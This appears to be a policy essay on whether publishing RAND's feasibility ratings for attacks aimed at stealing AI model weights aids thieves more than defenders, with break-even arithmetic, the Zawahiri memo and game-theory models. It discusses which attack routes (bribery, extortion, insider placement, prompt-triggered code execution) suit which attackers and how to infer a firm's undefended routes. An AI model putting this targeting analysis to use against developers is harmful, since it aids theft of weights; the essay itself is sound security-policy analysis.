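A warning is useful only if the people warned can act on it. Swire argued in 2001 that once defenders have repaired everything they can, disclosing a remaining flaw informs more attackers without improving the defence. Shevlane and Dafoe add that someone has to work on a solution, which then has to reach everyone who needs it at a bearable cost.

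Software usually does well on all these counts. Programmers can often write a patch in a few weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically over the internet. This helps explain why disclosing software flaws often favours defence, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare. Locks in apartment buildings and hotels where one master key opens every door are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary one. There was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and someone would have had to change the locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths accused the researcher, who came from computer security, of being irresponsible.

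Shevlane and Dafoe suspect that misuse of AI is often more like the locks than the software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit the ways they deal with one another. They give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

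Their conclusion is about research that criminals could use against the public, so it doesn't transfer directly to ratings of attacks on AI companies. Their reasoning that digital systems are usually easier to repair than buildings or human habits does apply. Good defences exist for the ordinary digital attacks in RAND's table. Even the physical and human attacks are easier to deal with than the fake telephone call, which exploits people's trust in familiar voices. A whole society can't easily change that habit, but only a few companies have to defend against the attacks in the table, for example by requiring two people to approve every copy of the weights.

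Defences against weaker attackers are also quicker to install. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most organisations with sensitive AI techniques could quickly adopt the measures in the lowest two of their five levels. The top two include measures such as shielded rooms and government-standard staff vetting, which may take years and need a government's help. They were writing about research secrets, but these measures would not be much quicker for a company protecting its model weights. This difference in speed favours publishing the ratings for attacks by amateurs and ordinary professionals, and is a reason for caution about publishing those for attacks by states. However, a company that needs years to prepare also has more reason to want an early warning.

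Defences against AI-specific attack vectors may not exist yet. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that researchers find it easier to publish attacks than defences. An attack paper needs one clear success, while a defence paper has to show that its method withstands every attack tried, and a later attack may still break it. A high feasibility rating for one of these vectors could therefore attract more people to the attack than to the defence.

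### The break-even point

With factors pointing in different directions, the next step is to ask how large each effect would have to be. Suppose publication raises the number of attempts by a class of attacker, N, by a proportion a, and each attempt's chance of success, p, by a proportion s. Suppose also that defenders respond by cutting success by a proportion d. Then, adding up the classes as before,

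expected thefts without publication = sum of N × p

expected thefts with publication = sum of N(1 + a) × p(1 + s) × (1 − d)

Publication reduces theft if the second total is smaller. Only the improvement defenders would not have made after a private briefing counts towards d.

An illustrative example with a single class of attacker shows the size of the effects. The figures are invented. Without publication, attackers make 100 attempts a year and 2 percent succeed, so we expect 2.0 thefts. Publication then raises attempts by 5 percent, to 105, and success per attempt by 5 percent, to 2.1 percent. If defenders do nothing, we expect 105 × 0.021, or about 2.2 thefts. To get back to 2.0, they have to cut the chance of success from 2.1 percent to about 1.9 percent, a reduction of about 9.3 percent. In general,

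break-even d = 1 − 1 / ((1 + a)(1 + s))

N and p have dropped out, so for a single class we need to know only the proportional change that publication would cause in attackers' and defenders' behaviour, not how many thefts to expect. This helps because nobody outside the intelligence services is likely to have a good estimate of N.

A theft usually takes several steps, and a cut of 9.3 percent at any one of them has the same effect on the whole chain. A developer could achieve this cut by improving a single defence, as long as thieves can't bypass it. By the same arithmetic, though, attackers need to get only 5 percent better at one step.

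### When the defence comes late

The example so far assumes that everyone reacts at once. In practice, an attacker may be able to change plans the day the table appears, while a security team has to get a budget, hire people and install equipment. If defenders achieve nothing until a fraction f of the year has passed, they need a cut of the original 9.3 percent divided by (1 − f) to break even by the end of the year.

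| Delay before defences improve | Cut needed to break even within a year |
|---|---|
| None | 9.3% |
| 3 months | 12.4% |
| 6 months | 18.6% |
| 9 months | 37.2% |
| 11 months | Impossible |

A delay matters less over a longer period, but a small improvement takes a long time to make up for it. Suppose defenders wait six months and then cut attackers' success by 10 percent. The delay allows about 0.1 extra thefts, and the improvement prevents only about 0.016 a year, so publication does net harm for more than six years. With a cut of 15 percent, the improvement offsets the extra thefts in about ten months.

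Attackers can act quickly when they have little left to prepare. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of software flaws, found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster than limited disclosure did. But a ratings table is much less ready to use than the details of a flaw, and an operation in RAND's OC4 class takes about a year. If attackers also need six months to change their plans, most of the defenders' disadvantage disappears. The attackers' advantage may also fade, because they would have learned some of the same things from experience, while improvements to defences last. The delay is therefore most worrying where the attack is quick and the defence is slow.

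### What the formula leaves out

Adding up thefts treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that we expect 1.5 thefts by criminals and 0.5 by states without publication, and 1.3 and 0.6 with it. The total falls from 2.0 to 1.9. But if a theft by a state does three times as much harm as one by criminals, total harm rises from 3.0 to 3.1, counting each theft by criminals as 1. To account for such differences, we would multiply the expected thefts by each class of attacker by the harm one of its thefts does. It isn't obvious which class should get the largest weight. A hostile state could do more with a stolen model but would probably keep it to itself, while criminals might sell it to anyone or put it online.

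Once a model's weights are freely available online, stealing them again does almost no further harm. If all the attempts in the main example were independent attacks on one model, the chance of at least one theft would be about 87 percent without publication and 89 percent with publication if defenders did nothing. By this measure, publication does less harm than the 10 percent rise in expected thefts suggests, mainly because the model would probably have been stolen anyway.

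If models keep becoming more capable, a theft in three years will probably be worse than one today. Accepting a few more thefts now might then be worthwhile in return for better defences later, which weakens the argument from delay.

The formula also uses a single chance of success for each class, although attackers can choose between routes. If a developer makes bribery harder, the same gang may turn to extortion, which would make d much smaller than the improvement against bribery. Defenders who spend their whole budget on the highest-rated attacks may even leave the next-best route more exposed than before.

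Finally, publication affects more than theft. Better security costs money and slows research, and public information about risk has uses beyond preventing attacks, such as helping outsiders hold companies to account. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave the wider benefits of openness out of their framework. They warn that the framework should be only one input into a decision, because a publication that makes misuse somewhat worse could still be worthwhile.

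## What could an attacker learn from the ratings?

How much RAND's table helps a thief depends on how much the thief already knows and how well the column for the thief's class separates good routes from bad ones. A column that gives nearly every route the same rating is little help in choosing between them, however accurate it is. A rough test is to pick two of the 38 routes at random and see whether the column rates them differently. The counts below use the ratings of Nevo and colleagues.

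| Class | Routes rated 4 or 5 | Routes rated 1 | Pairs of routes with different ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 28 | 43% |
| OC2 | 2 | 23 | 57% |
| OC3 | 13 | 9 | 78% |
| OC4 | 18 | 1 | 78% |
| OC5 | 29 | 0 | 65% |

Amateurs fail at most things and the strongest states succeed at most things, so the columns for OC3 and OC4 do the most sorting.

### Amateurs and lone professionals

An amateur's best routes are unpatched software, social engineering and exposed credentials, all rated 3. These are some of the most familiar attacks in computing, and anyone planning to break into an AI company probably already knows about stolen passwords. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe unpatched software as one of the most common ways in for attackers of every ability. They also repeat the 2024 study's figures on careless handling of credentials: 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky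 notes, and 5.5 of every 1,000 changes that programmers save to the code-sharing site GitHub contain unprotected secrets.

The OC2 column differs from the OC1 column in only nine places, each by one point. Unpatched software and social engineering rise to 4. Of the routes that score 3, only prompt-triggered code execution might have surprised a professional hacker in 2024. In this attack, the attacker uses the text given to an AI model to make it run commands. RAND marks that row with an asterisk, which it uses for attacks that could change very rapidly, so the rating is probably out of date.

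The low ratings could save weak attackers some wasted effort, but few lone hackers were planning to plant an employee or attack a data centre by force. The ratings might also deter some people from trying.

A novice could learn more from the text around the table than from the ratings themselves. To show how accessible some attacks are, Nevo and colleagues mention a $180 gadget that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND could have cut that example without changing any of the ratings.

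### States

States can use nearly all of the table, but they have better information of their own. Nevo and colleagues cite a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Agencies with that much practice know which of their methods have worked, whereas RAND's experts disagreed most about the ratings for states.

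The OC5 column would also be a poor planning tool even if every number in it were right. Twenty routes share the top rating, which covers everything above 80 percent. A route that fails one time in six gets the same rating as one that fails one time in a hundred, and that difference would matter a great deal to a spy agency that wants to stay hidden.

A strong state could learn what defenders believe. Suppose a spy agency has a reliable way of planting backdoors in access control products. RAND gives this route only a 2 for both state classes, so the agency might guess that companies don't worry about it much. The low ratings would then interest the agency more than the high ones. The gain is probably modest, because RAND recommends a defence against any route that scores above 1, and the agency has other ways to find out what a company is guarding against.

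OC4 is a broad class that includes many of the world's intelligence agencies. Some of them may never have tried to steal from an AI developer, and they could learn something from the AI-specific rows. OC4 attackers get a 5 for tampering with the software that developers use to build models, but only a 2 for model extraction, which means inferring the weights from a model's answers. An agency about to spend a year on extraction might change its mind. But the ratings would be weak evidence for that decision, since most of RAND's experts agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

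### Crime syndicates

Syndicates (OC3) seem to have the most to gain from the ratings. A syndicate has ten professionals and up to a million dollars, but lacks a state's archive of past operations. The OC3 ratings distinguish between attack routes at least as well as those for any other class, and the experts agreed more about OC3 than about states. Syndicates therefore come close to what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, where attackers could use a piece of knowledge but might not have found it themselves.

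The ratings also rise most between the lone professional (OC2) and the syndicate (OC3). The 38 ratings add up to 51 for OC1, 60 for OC2, 101 for OC3, 131 for OC4 and 161 for OC5. Eleven routes gain two points or more between OC2 and OC3, including bribery and extortion, which rise from 1 to 4.

| Kind of route | Routes that gain two or more points from OC2 to OC3 | What RAND reports about expert opinion |
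|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hacking | Finding unknown software flaws; expanding illegitimate access | Little variation |
| AI-specific | Flaws in machine learning software; tampering with its supply chain | Agreement that the feasibility is very uncertain |
| Physical access | Sensitive systems; planted portable devices; devices in other locations | Wide variation |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment; code the company builds on | Wide variation |
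| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation; extortion | Wide variation |

A gang can learn from comparing the routes within its own column, but not from the size of the jump, because it already knows that it has more money than a lone hacker. Of the 13 routes that score 4 or 5 for OC3, only five are ordinary hacking. A gang that has only ever hacked might be surprised to see bribery rated as highly as finding an unknown software flaw.

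However, the ratings the experts agreed on most are the least likely to be new to attackers. A hacking syndicate routinely finds software flaws and widens its access after a break-in. It might learn something from the ratings for bribery, physical access and supply chains, but the experts' opinions on those varied widely. The syndicate would get some ideas from the table, but it would still have to find out whether they work against a particular company.

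Insiders also belong to OC3, and they would learn even less. A resentful researcher already knows which doors are locked at work.

Attackers also managed without the table before 2024, since most of its rows describe attacks that had already succeeded somewhere. The table could still help a gang choose an attack more quickly, or choose one that only other gangs had tried. In the break-even formula, s is the proportion by which publication raises an attacker's chance of success. It is probably close to zero for amateurs and the strongest states, and highest for syndicates and inexperienced intelligence agencies.

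### Zawahiri's memo

The best-known evidence that public warnings can steer an attacker is a message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to al-Qaeda's military chief, Mohammed Atef. He wrote it on 15 April 1999, about chemical and biological weapons. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, reproduces part of the message. Zawahiri wrote of the weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials.

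The quotation is reasonably well sourced. Alan Cullison, a reporter for the Wall Street Journal, bought two computers in Kabul for $1,100 after the American-led attack on Afghanistan. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarised Cullison's account in The Atlantic, thieves had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell. The desktop held nearly a thousand text documents. The accounts differ on some details. In the West Point article, the seller says the computers came from Atef's office, while ArtsJournal reports that Zawahiri was the desktop's main user. The difference hardly matters here, because the message was from one of these men to the other. The West Point article takes its English text from Cullison, and most of the documents were in Arabic, so the exact phrase about drawing attention may depend on a translation.

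It is less clear whether Zawahiri was right about how al-Qaeda became interested. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, traced the interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Another possible source is William Cohen, the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington's population. A photograph of this reportedly turned up in Afghanistan. But the Combating Terrorism Center notes that the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s already included a committee on weapons of mass destruction. Harmouch (2026) likewise writes that the group's leaders considered acquiring such weapons an obligation years before the attacks of 2001.

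The publicity therefore probably didn't make al-Qaeda want terrible weapons, but it may have made one kind look cheaper and easier than the others. This is still an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, because the harm comes from drawing an adversary's attention to one of many known ideas.

The project that followed went badly. Zawahiri and Atef began it in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Their first scientist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His replacement had only a bachelor's degree, and al-Qaeda abandoned its laboratory when the American-led coalition intervened in October 2001. A second article from the Combating Terrorism Center calls the group's research strictly amateur. Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and also failed with anthrax.

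So the warnings that drew Zawahiri's attention had exaggerated how easy the weapons were to make. They may have led al-Qaeda to waste time on a project it was unlikely to complete. Its failure was partly luck, since a group with more money or a few more years might have succeeded. Still, the memo is better evidence that public warnings can affect what attackers try than that they help attackers succeed.

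After public alarm had raised his interest, Zawahiri turned to the technical literature. He told Atef that he had read most of a book on the subject, and attached a list of further books and journal articles. A table like RAND's would be more useful at this second stage, when someone has already decided to attack and is looking for a method.

The memo also shows how hard it would be to learn that a thief had used RAND's table. The memo came to light more than two years after Zawahiri wrote it, and only because someone looted an office and sold the computers to a journalist. A victim's records wouldn't show that the thief had read a report. A lack of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that attackers ignore such tables.

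### "Feasible for amateurs"

The claim that amateurs can carry out some attacks on AI companies could spread like the claim that anyone could make a biological weapon. It is short and alarming, and a journalist can repeat it without its definitions. In the 2024 table, amateurs have about an even chance of success with three routes, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that several vectors are feasible even for the least capable attackers.

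Amateurs, however, already use these methods and don't need RAND to tell them about phishing emails. They might learn that AI developers are possible targets. Someone who steals passwords from online shoppers may never have thought of trying an AI company, and a headline saying that amateurs could steal from one might give them the idea.

That person would probably fail, because a theft usually takes several steps and leading developers are much better defended than the company in RAND's table.

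Under the break-even formula, if publicity raised the number of amateur attempts by 20 percent and changed nothing else, defenders would have to cut the success rate by about 17 percent to offset it. The extra attempts would still add very few thefts if amateurs rarely succeed. Suppose, using invented figures, that amateurs make 1,000 attempts a year and one in 100,000 succeeds. We would expect 0.01 thefts a year, and the extra attempts would add 0.002. Now suppose that syndicates make 20 attempts a year, that 2 percent succeed, and that the table raises their success rate by 5 percent, to 2.1 percent. This would add 0.02 thefts a year, ten times as many as the extra amateur attempts. A small improvement in a syndicate's choice of route could therefore matter more than a larger increase in amateur attempts.

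### Combining the table with news about a company

RAND's ratings describe an imaginary company, but readers can combine them with what they know about a real one. Suppose a developer announces that it defends against attackers only up to OC3. Under RAND's rule for matching defences to levels, the developer may have no special defence against attack routes that score 1 for the first three classes of attacker but more than 1 for a state.

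Nevo and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of these routes are likely infeasible for anyone but a state. They count about a dozen in their summary and eight in their chapter on attack vectors, but the table lists nine.

| Route that scores 1 up to OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional backdoors in the access control system | 2 | 2 |
| Model extraction | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 2 | 3 |
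| Evasion of physical access control | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |
| Candidate placement | 3 | 5 |
| Organizational leverage attacks | 3 | 5 |

The count of eight may leave out military takeover, the only one of the nine that still scores 1 at OC4. It belongs on the list by the chapter's definition, because it scores above 1 at OC5.

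A list of routes that a named company may have left open is less alarming than it sounds, because RAND thinks everyone except a state will probably fail on those routes. If a syndicate learned that a developer had no special defence against planted employees, it would still have at most a 20 percent chance of planting one. States are best placed to use the list, but they also need it least. Even for an ordinary state operation, only three of the nine routes reach a rating of 3.

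The list is also unreliable. A defence that stops a syndicate may not stop a state that uses the same route. For example, eavesdropping is not among the nine, though it scores 2 at OC3 and 4 at OC4. A developer secure against OC3 would have some protection against it, but perhaps too little to stop an intelligence agency. The developer may also have installed some of the stronger defences early.

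The inference is more dangerous when the company's security is weaker. If a developer admitted that it could stop only OC2 attackers, readers could add 14 routes that score 1 for OC1 and OC2 but more than 1 for OC3. These include bribery and extortion, which both score 4 for syndicates. Criminals could act on this, and there are far more criminal groups than states with strong cyber forces.

The Financial Times account of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies at or just below SL3. "Just below" would interest a criminal because it suggests that some defences against syndicates may be missing. The account did not identify which ones. RAND's table narrows the possibilities to 14 routes, but a gang would still have to test them against companies that probably have most of the defences in place.

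Leaving out the ratings would only partly prevent this. Anyone who knows what SL3 means can work out that a company at that level may be vulnerable to attacks by states. The published lists of defences for each level also show what a company at SL3 would have to add to reach SL4. The ratings add an estimate of which gaps are worth trying to exploit.

### When spending gives a weakness away

A company can also reveal a weakness through what it chooses to protect. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines this problem using game theory. As Hausken describes the set-up in *Choosing what to protect*, a defender divides its resources between two assets, and only the defender knows how vulnerable one of them is. The defender moves first, so the attacker may learn something from how the defender divides them.

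A defender who spends more on a weak asset reduces the damage if someone attacks it, but the attacker may infer from the spending that the asset is weak and become more likely to attack.

An invented example shows how a repair can backfire. A company has two data centres, and everyone knows that an attack on the second would succeed 45 percent of the time. An attack on the first would normally succeed 30 percent of the time, but there is a one in three chance that the centre has a hidden fault that would raise the figure to 60 percent. An attacker who doesn't know whether the fault exists estimates an average success rate of 40 percent for the first centre and so chooses the second.

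Suppose the fault exists and the company can reduce the attacker's chance of success at the first centre from 60 to 50 percent, but only by hiring builders whom the attacker will see. If the company would hire them only when there is a fault, their arrival reveals the fault. The attacker then switches from the second centre, where the chance is 45 percent, to the first, where it is now 50, so the company would have done better to leave the fault alone. A repair that reduced the chance to 35 percent would have been safe, because the attacker would still have preferred the second centre.

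Powell found that the answer depends on how much protection an extra dollar buys. If weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones, secrecy generally matters more than repair, and the defender does best to spend the same way whether or not a site is weak. If weak sites are easier to improve, repairing them may be worth the risk of revealing them.

Many digital weaknesses probably belong to the second group, since a company can often repair a software flaw cheaply and out of sight. Weaknesses in buildings and staff vetting are more often expensive to fix, and the fixes are harder to hide. Outsiders can see construction work and read the job advertisement for a company's first insider-threat specialist. Defences against states rely more on such measures, so the case for secrecy is stronger for them.

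RAND's table and lists of defences could make these signals easier to interpret. Someone who notices that a developer is shielding rooms against radio emissions can look up which attack this prevents and which attackers can carry it out. But the lists can also help companies hide their weaknesses. If a developer installs every defence on a public list, its spending doesn't reveal where it was weak. This is close to the best strategy in Powell's model when secrecy matters most. A company that installs only the few defences it needs most will still reveal its weaknesses.

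An attacker also can't safely assume that an unguarded route is a mistake. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender with several locations to protect and an attacker who picks one of them. In the model, the defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended, and sometimes prefers to keep it more vulnerable even when reducing the risk would cost nothing. This can make sense if closing one route would send the attacker to another that matters more. A developer might leave an old office lightly guarded for this reason, if nothing in it leads to the weights. But the result depends on the assumptions. Hausken describes a later model in which the defender knows only the range of values the attacker might place on each target, and that defender leaves no target undefended.

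Both models simplify the problem of protecting model weights. A thief isn't limited to one route and may need several. The models apply best to an expensive operation that the attacker can't easily repeat, such as a physical intrusion.

### What AI changes for the attacker

An attacker can now ask an AI model to rank the ways into a company by how hard they would be for a gang with a million dollars, and get a plausible table in minutes. This makes RAND's table less useful to attackers than it was in 2024. The table still adds some information, because a chatbot can't interview government security specialists about attacks that never became public.

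The chatbot may also be drawing on RAND's report, which has been online since 2024. If so, anyone can generate a similar table partly because RAND published the report, so being able to generate one doesn't prove that publication made no difference. It does mean that withdrawing the report now would achieve little.

AI also lets weaker attackers act on more of what they read. RAND's classes depend on expertise as well as money, and an AI model can supply some of the expertise. If it made amateurs as capable as a lone professional (OC2), nine of their ratings would rise by a point and two routes would be rated 4 for them. It would be much more dangerous if AI made a lone professional as capable as a syndicate, because the number of routes rated 4 or 5 would then rise from two to 13.

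AI can't provide everything that a syndicate has. Of the 11 routes that the lone professional would gain, eight are mainly technical. The other three are planting a device, bribery and extortion, which require someone on site, money or leverage over an employee. As a rough guess, AI could therefore close about two thirds of the gap between OC2 and OC3, starting with the software routes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that AI has so far mainly helped attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale. Attackers who rely on familiar methods have little need for a better list of attack routes.

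But an attacker who lacks skill can compensate by making many attempts. RAND's ratings are for single operations, so they increasingly understate the danger from an attacker who can run many at once. A defence that stops the first attempt on a company will often stop the rest, but an attacker can also spread attempts over many companies.

The table's age now limits its value to attackers. The OC1 column describes what an amateur could do in 2024 with the AI models of that time. An updated table would show which professional methods amateurs had since become able to use, and weak attackers could learn more from that than from the original. A new edition can therefore be more hazardous than the last, even if the rating scale and the list of routes stay the same.

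AI also makes it easier to combine documents. A person would need patience to compare RAND's two reports with a security standard, a company's own statements and the latest news, and then work out which attack routes the company had probably left open. An AI model can make a first attempt in minutes. It may be wrong for the same reasons a human reader would be, but attackers can check its answers against the real company. Leaving the ratings out of a report, or scattering the information across several documents, therefore protects companies less than it did when someone had to read them all.

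## What do defenders and policymakers gain from the ratings?

The clearest use of the ratings so far has been by RAND itself, to decide which defences a company needs at each of the five security levels. RAND also published the table, so anyone can check those decisions.

### From a rating to a defence

Under RAND's rule, defences against an attack vector start at the security level (SL) that matches the lowest class of attacker rated above 1 for it. Protection against bribery therefore starts at SL3, and protection against candidate placement starts at SL4.

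RAND's lists of defences follow this pattern. The threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 introduces an insider threat programme, cuts the number of people with access to the weights, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. SL4 adds a more advanced programme, occasional integrity tests for employees, and vetting of investors. The vetting matches another row of the table, the "organizational leverage attack", in which an adversary gains financial or legal power over a company. That attack also first scores above 1 at OC4.

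Applying the rule to all 38 rows of RAND's table shows how much each level adds.

| Level | Routes that first need a defence | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | 10 | Social engineering, exposed credentials |
| SL2 | 5 | Unknown software flaws, tampering with AI software suppliers |
| SL3 | 14 | Bribery, extortion, eavesdropping |
| SL4 | 8 | Candidate placement, side-channel attacks |
| SL5 | 1 | Military takeover |

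SL3 adds almost as many new attack routes as the first two levels combined. SL5 adds only one, but 24 of the 38 ratings rise between OC4 and OC5, so a company moving to SL5 also has to strengthen defences it already has. For side-channel attacks, for example, SL4 requires protection against only the simplest ways of reading a machine's stray emissions, while SL5 requires advanced measures.

The ratings let outsiders see why RAND puts the vetting of investors at SL4 and challenge the specific rating they disagree with. For example, someone who thinks a crime syndicate could plant an employee needs to argue only that the OC3 rating for that attack should be 2 instead of 1, which would make protection start at SL3.

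The ratings also let readers spot apparent exceptions that they would otherwise miss. Prompt-triggered code execution scores 2 for amateurs, so defences should begin at SL1, but the first measures to make the AI model itself more resistant appear at SL2. There may be a good reason for this, since RAND also considered how defences interact and took general advice from its experts.

Anyone can also test the rule itself, which treats an attack as feasible once its chance of success passes 20 percent. If a regulator accepted a chance of up to 40 percent, and so counted only scores above 2, then 28 of the 38 routes would get their first defence at a higher level or not at all. Eavesdropping would move from SL3 to SL4. Bribery and candidate placement would stay at their current levels, so the case for those levels doesn't depend on RAND's choice of 20 percent rather than 40.

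The 2026 report on research secrets lacks these ratings, so its readers have less to go on when experts disagree about a defense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing, were necessary or worth the cost, while experts from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential. The report puts soundproof rooms at the fourth of its five levels, but a company that has to pay for one can't look up how likely the experts thought each class of attacker was to eavesdrop successfully.

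This checking is probably most useful at SL3, where RAND's experts argued over the details of the defences but broadly agreed about what attackers can do. Few people need the table for SL1 and SL2, because the experts largely agreed on what those levels should contain. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, but the ratings for state attackers are also the least certain. Unfortunately, criminals have the most to learn from the OC3 column, which corresponds to SL3.

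### A common scale

RAND said it aimed to build a shared understanding of how a company's security measures translate into actual security. Several AI developers had by then promised stronger protection for more dangerous models, often naming the kinds of attacker they meant to stop, but according to RAND none of their policies had yet set out concrete plans for the security measures. Widely used guides such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework let each organisation define its own requirements. That may be fine when a company is risking only its own money, but it means a government can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing by "secure against criminals".

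The attacker classes and security levels solve most of this problem without the ratings. A minister and a company's head of security can discuss whether SL3 is enough without looking at any of the 190 ratings. They do need to specify what the level covers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research secrets at level 2, so saying "we are at level 4" could mislead.

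The ratings help more when people disagree about the threat. Two experts who can't agree whether a company is safe from syndicates can find the rows in the OC3 column where their ratings differ. RAND also suggests that a security team compare its own estimates with the table, then adjust for what it knows privately. A team that had given bribery a 1 at OC3 would see that the experts' central view was 4.

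This matters because RAND found that even some senior security experts presume certain attacks are infeasible. But a real case may persuade them more than a rating. Military takeover of a data centre sounds fanciful, and its rating of 2 for the strongest states would not persuade a sceptic. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat the 2024 study's example of the Myanmar army sending armed soldiers into data centres across the country during the 2021 coup. RAND could have published such examples without the ratings. The ratings add most where people know an attack is possible but disagree about who could carry it out.

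The ratings also help in arguments about money. If a head of security wants to pay for an insider threat programme but the finance director thinks hackers are the real danger, the head of security can point out that the table gives a syndicate the same rating, 4, for bribery as for exploiting exposed credentials. RAND adds that extra spending against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

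However, the ratings measure attacks, and a budget also depends on how well defences work. In an invented example, a syndicate has a 70 percent chance of success by either of two routes. Spending $200,000 on better credential handling would cut the chance of success by the first route to 20 percent, while a $2 million insider programme would cut it to 55 percent for the second. Both routes score 4, but the first defence is a far better buy. The table also doesn't address two questions that RAND's experts argued about fiercely: whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen or fewer, and whether it should limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

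There is also little evidence that the ratings have helped anyone secure funding for defenses. Around the time of RAND's interim report in 2023, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that protecting the file containing its model weights took almost half of his time and more of the company's security resources than anything else. So at least one developer was already spending heavily before the final table appeared. RAND's 2024 report lists Clinton among the experts it thanks, so Anthropic may have influenced RAND as much as RAND influenced Anthropic.

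### Who uses the levels, and who uses the ratings

RAND's *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with the study's lead author, Sella Nevo, says the work on model weights set a security standard that many leading AI developers now use. It doesn't name the developers or any document that adopts the standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, counts 11 developers whose policies cover the security of model weights. Concern about weight security is thus common, but a policy can cover it without using RAND's levels, let alone its ratings.

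*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a national programme to protect American AI, gives the most specific account of company commitments. It reports that Google DeepMind planned, under its Frontier Safety Framework for managing severe risks, to raise security to SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo objects that this would not protect against cybercrime syndicates or insiders. He also reports that OpenAI's framework included no commitment to concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that significantly raised the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism.

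DeepMind's commitment, as Nevo describes it, refers to a level, so stating it or objecting to it requires only the definitions of the levels. The ratings would make the objection more precise by showing which 14 attack routes first become feasible for a criminal syndicate. Criminals could draw up the same list, but a regulator could use it to demand that the company explain what it had done about each route.

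The sprint proposal also relies on the levels. Nevo wants the White House to coordinate work on hardware, software, staff, buildings and security operations over two to three years, so that SL5 is available if it becomes necessary. Companies would not have to adopt it at once. A full-scale data centre at that level would cost tens of billions of dollars. The proposal reprints RAND's list of attack vectors without any ratings, repeating one vector and omitting another. None of its recommendations depends on whether a syndicate is rated 3 or 4 for a particular attack.

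The same is true of the SL5 standard and the security reviews that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. People have adopted RAND's names for levels of protection far more visibly than its estimates of what attackers can do.

Regulation could give the ratings a larger role. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, another RAND study, examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew up four options for AI:

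- The government sets and enforces standards for developers of high-risk models.
- Developers must meet security requirements before federal agencies can use their models.
- An industry body certifies companies that volunteer.
- Companies regulate themselves, with government help.

The first option has the strictest requirements and is the only one of the three formal regimes that explicitly requires protection against states. It is also the most expensive for industry. The study's summary bases these requirements on future NIST standards and mentions neither SL1 to SL5 nor the ratings.

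A regime of this kind could still use a feasibility table. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government should require some specific measures and some results. An inspector can check a required lock without any ratings. But to enforce a rule that a company must be able to stop a syndicate, the inspector has to know which attacks a syndicate could realistically try and whether an unusual defence covers them.

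But RAND could give an inspector the table in confidence, so the inspector's needs are a better argument for collecting ratings than for publishing them. The case for publication depends more on people who would never be on a private mailing list, such as independent researchers, the staff of a new AI company or officials in a country without a close relationship with RAND. They can use the public table to question the companies and RAND. It is hard to say how many have done so, because a security team that used the ratings to plan its defences would probably not disclose it.

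### When a low rating is false comfort

Defenders can also be misled by the ratings. A score of 1 looks like permission to ignore an attack, and under RAND's rule it partly is: a company can reach a given level without special defences against routes that score 1 for the matching attacker. But a 1 covers any chance of success up to 20 percent. Over n independent attempts, each with a chance p, the chance of at least one success is

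1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Every row below has the same rating.

| Chance per attempt | Rating | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 1 | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 1 | 89% | Almost 100% |

A defender who sees only a rating of 1 can't tell which row applies. Ten attempts might give the attackers a 1 percent or an 89 percent chance of success.

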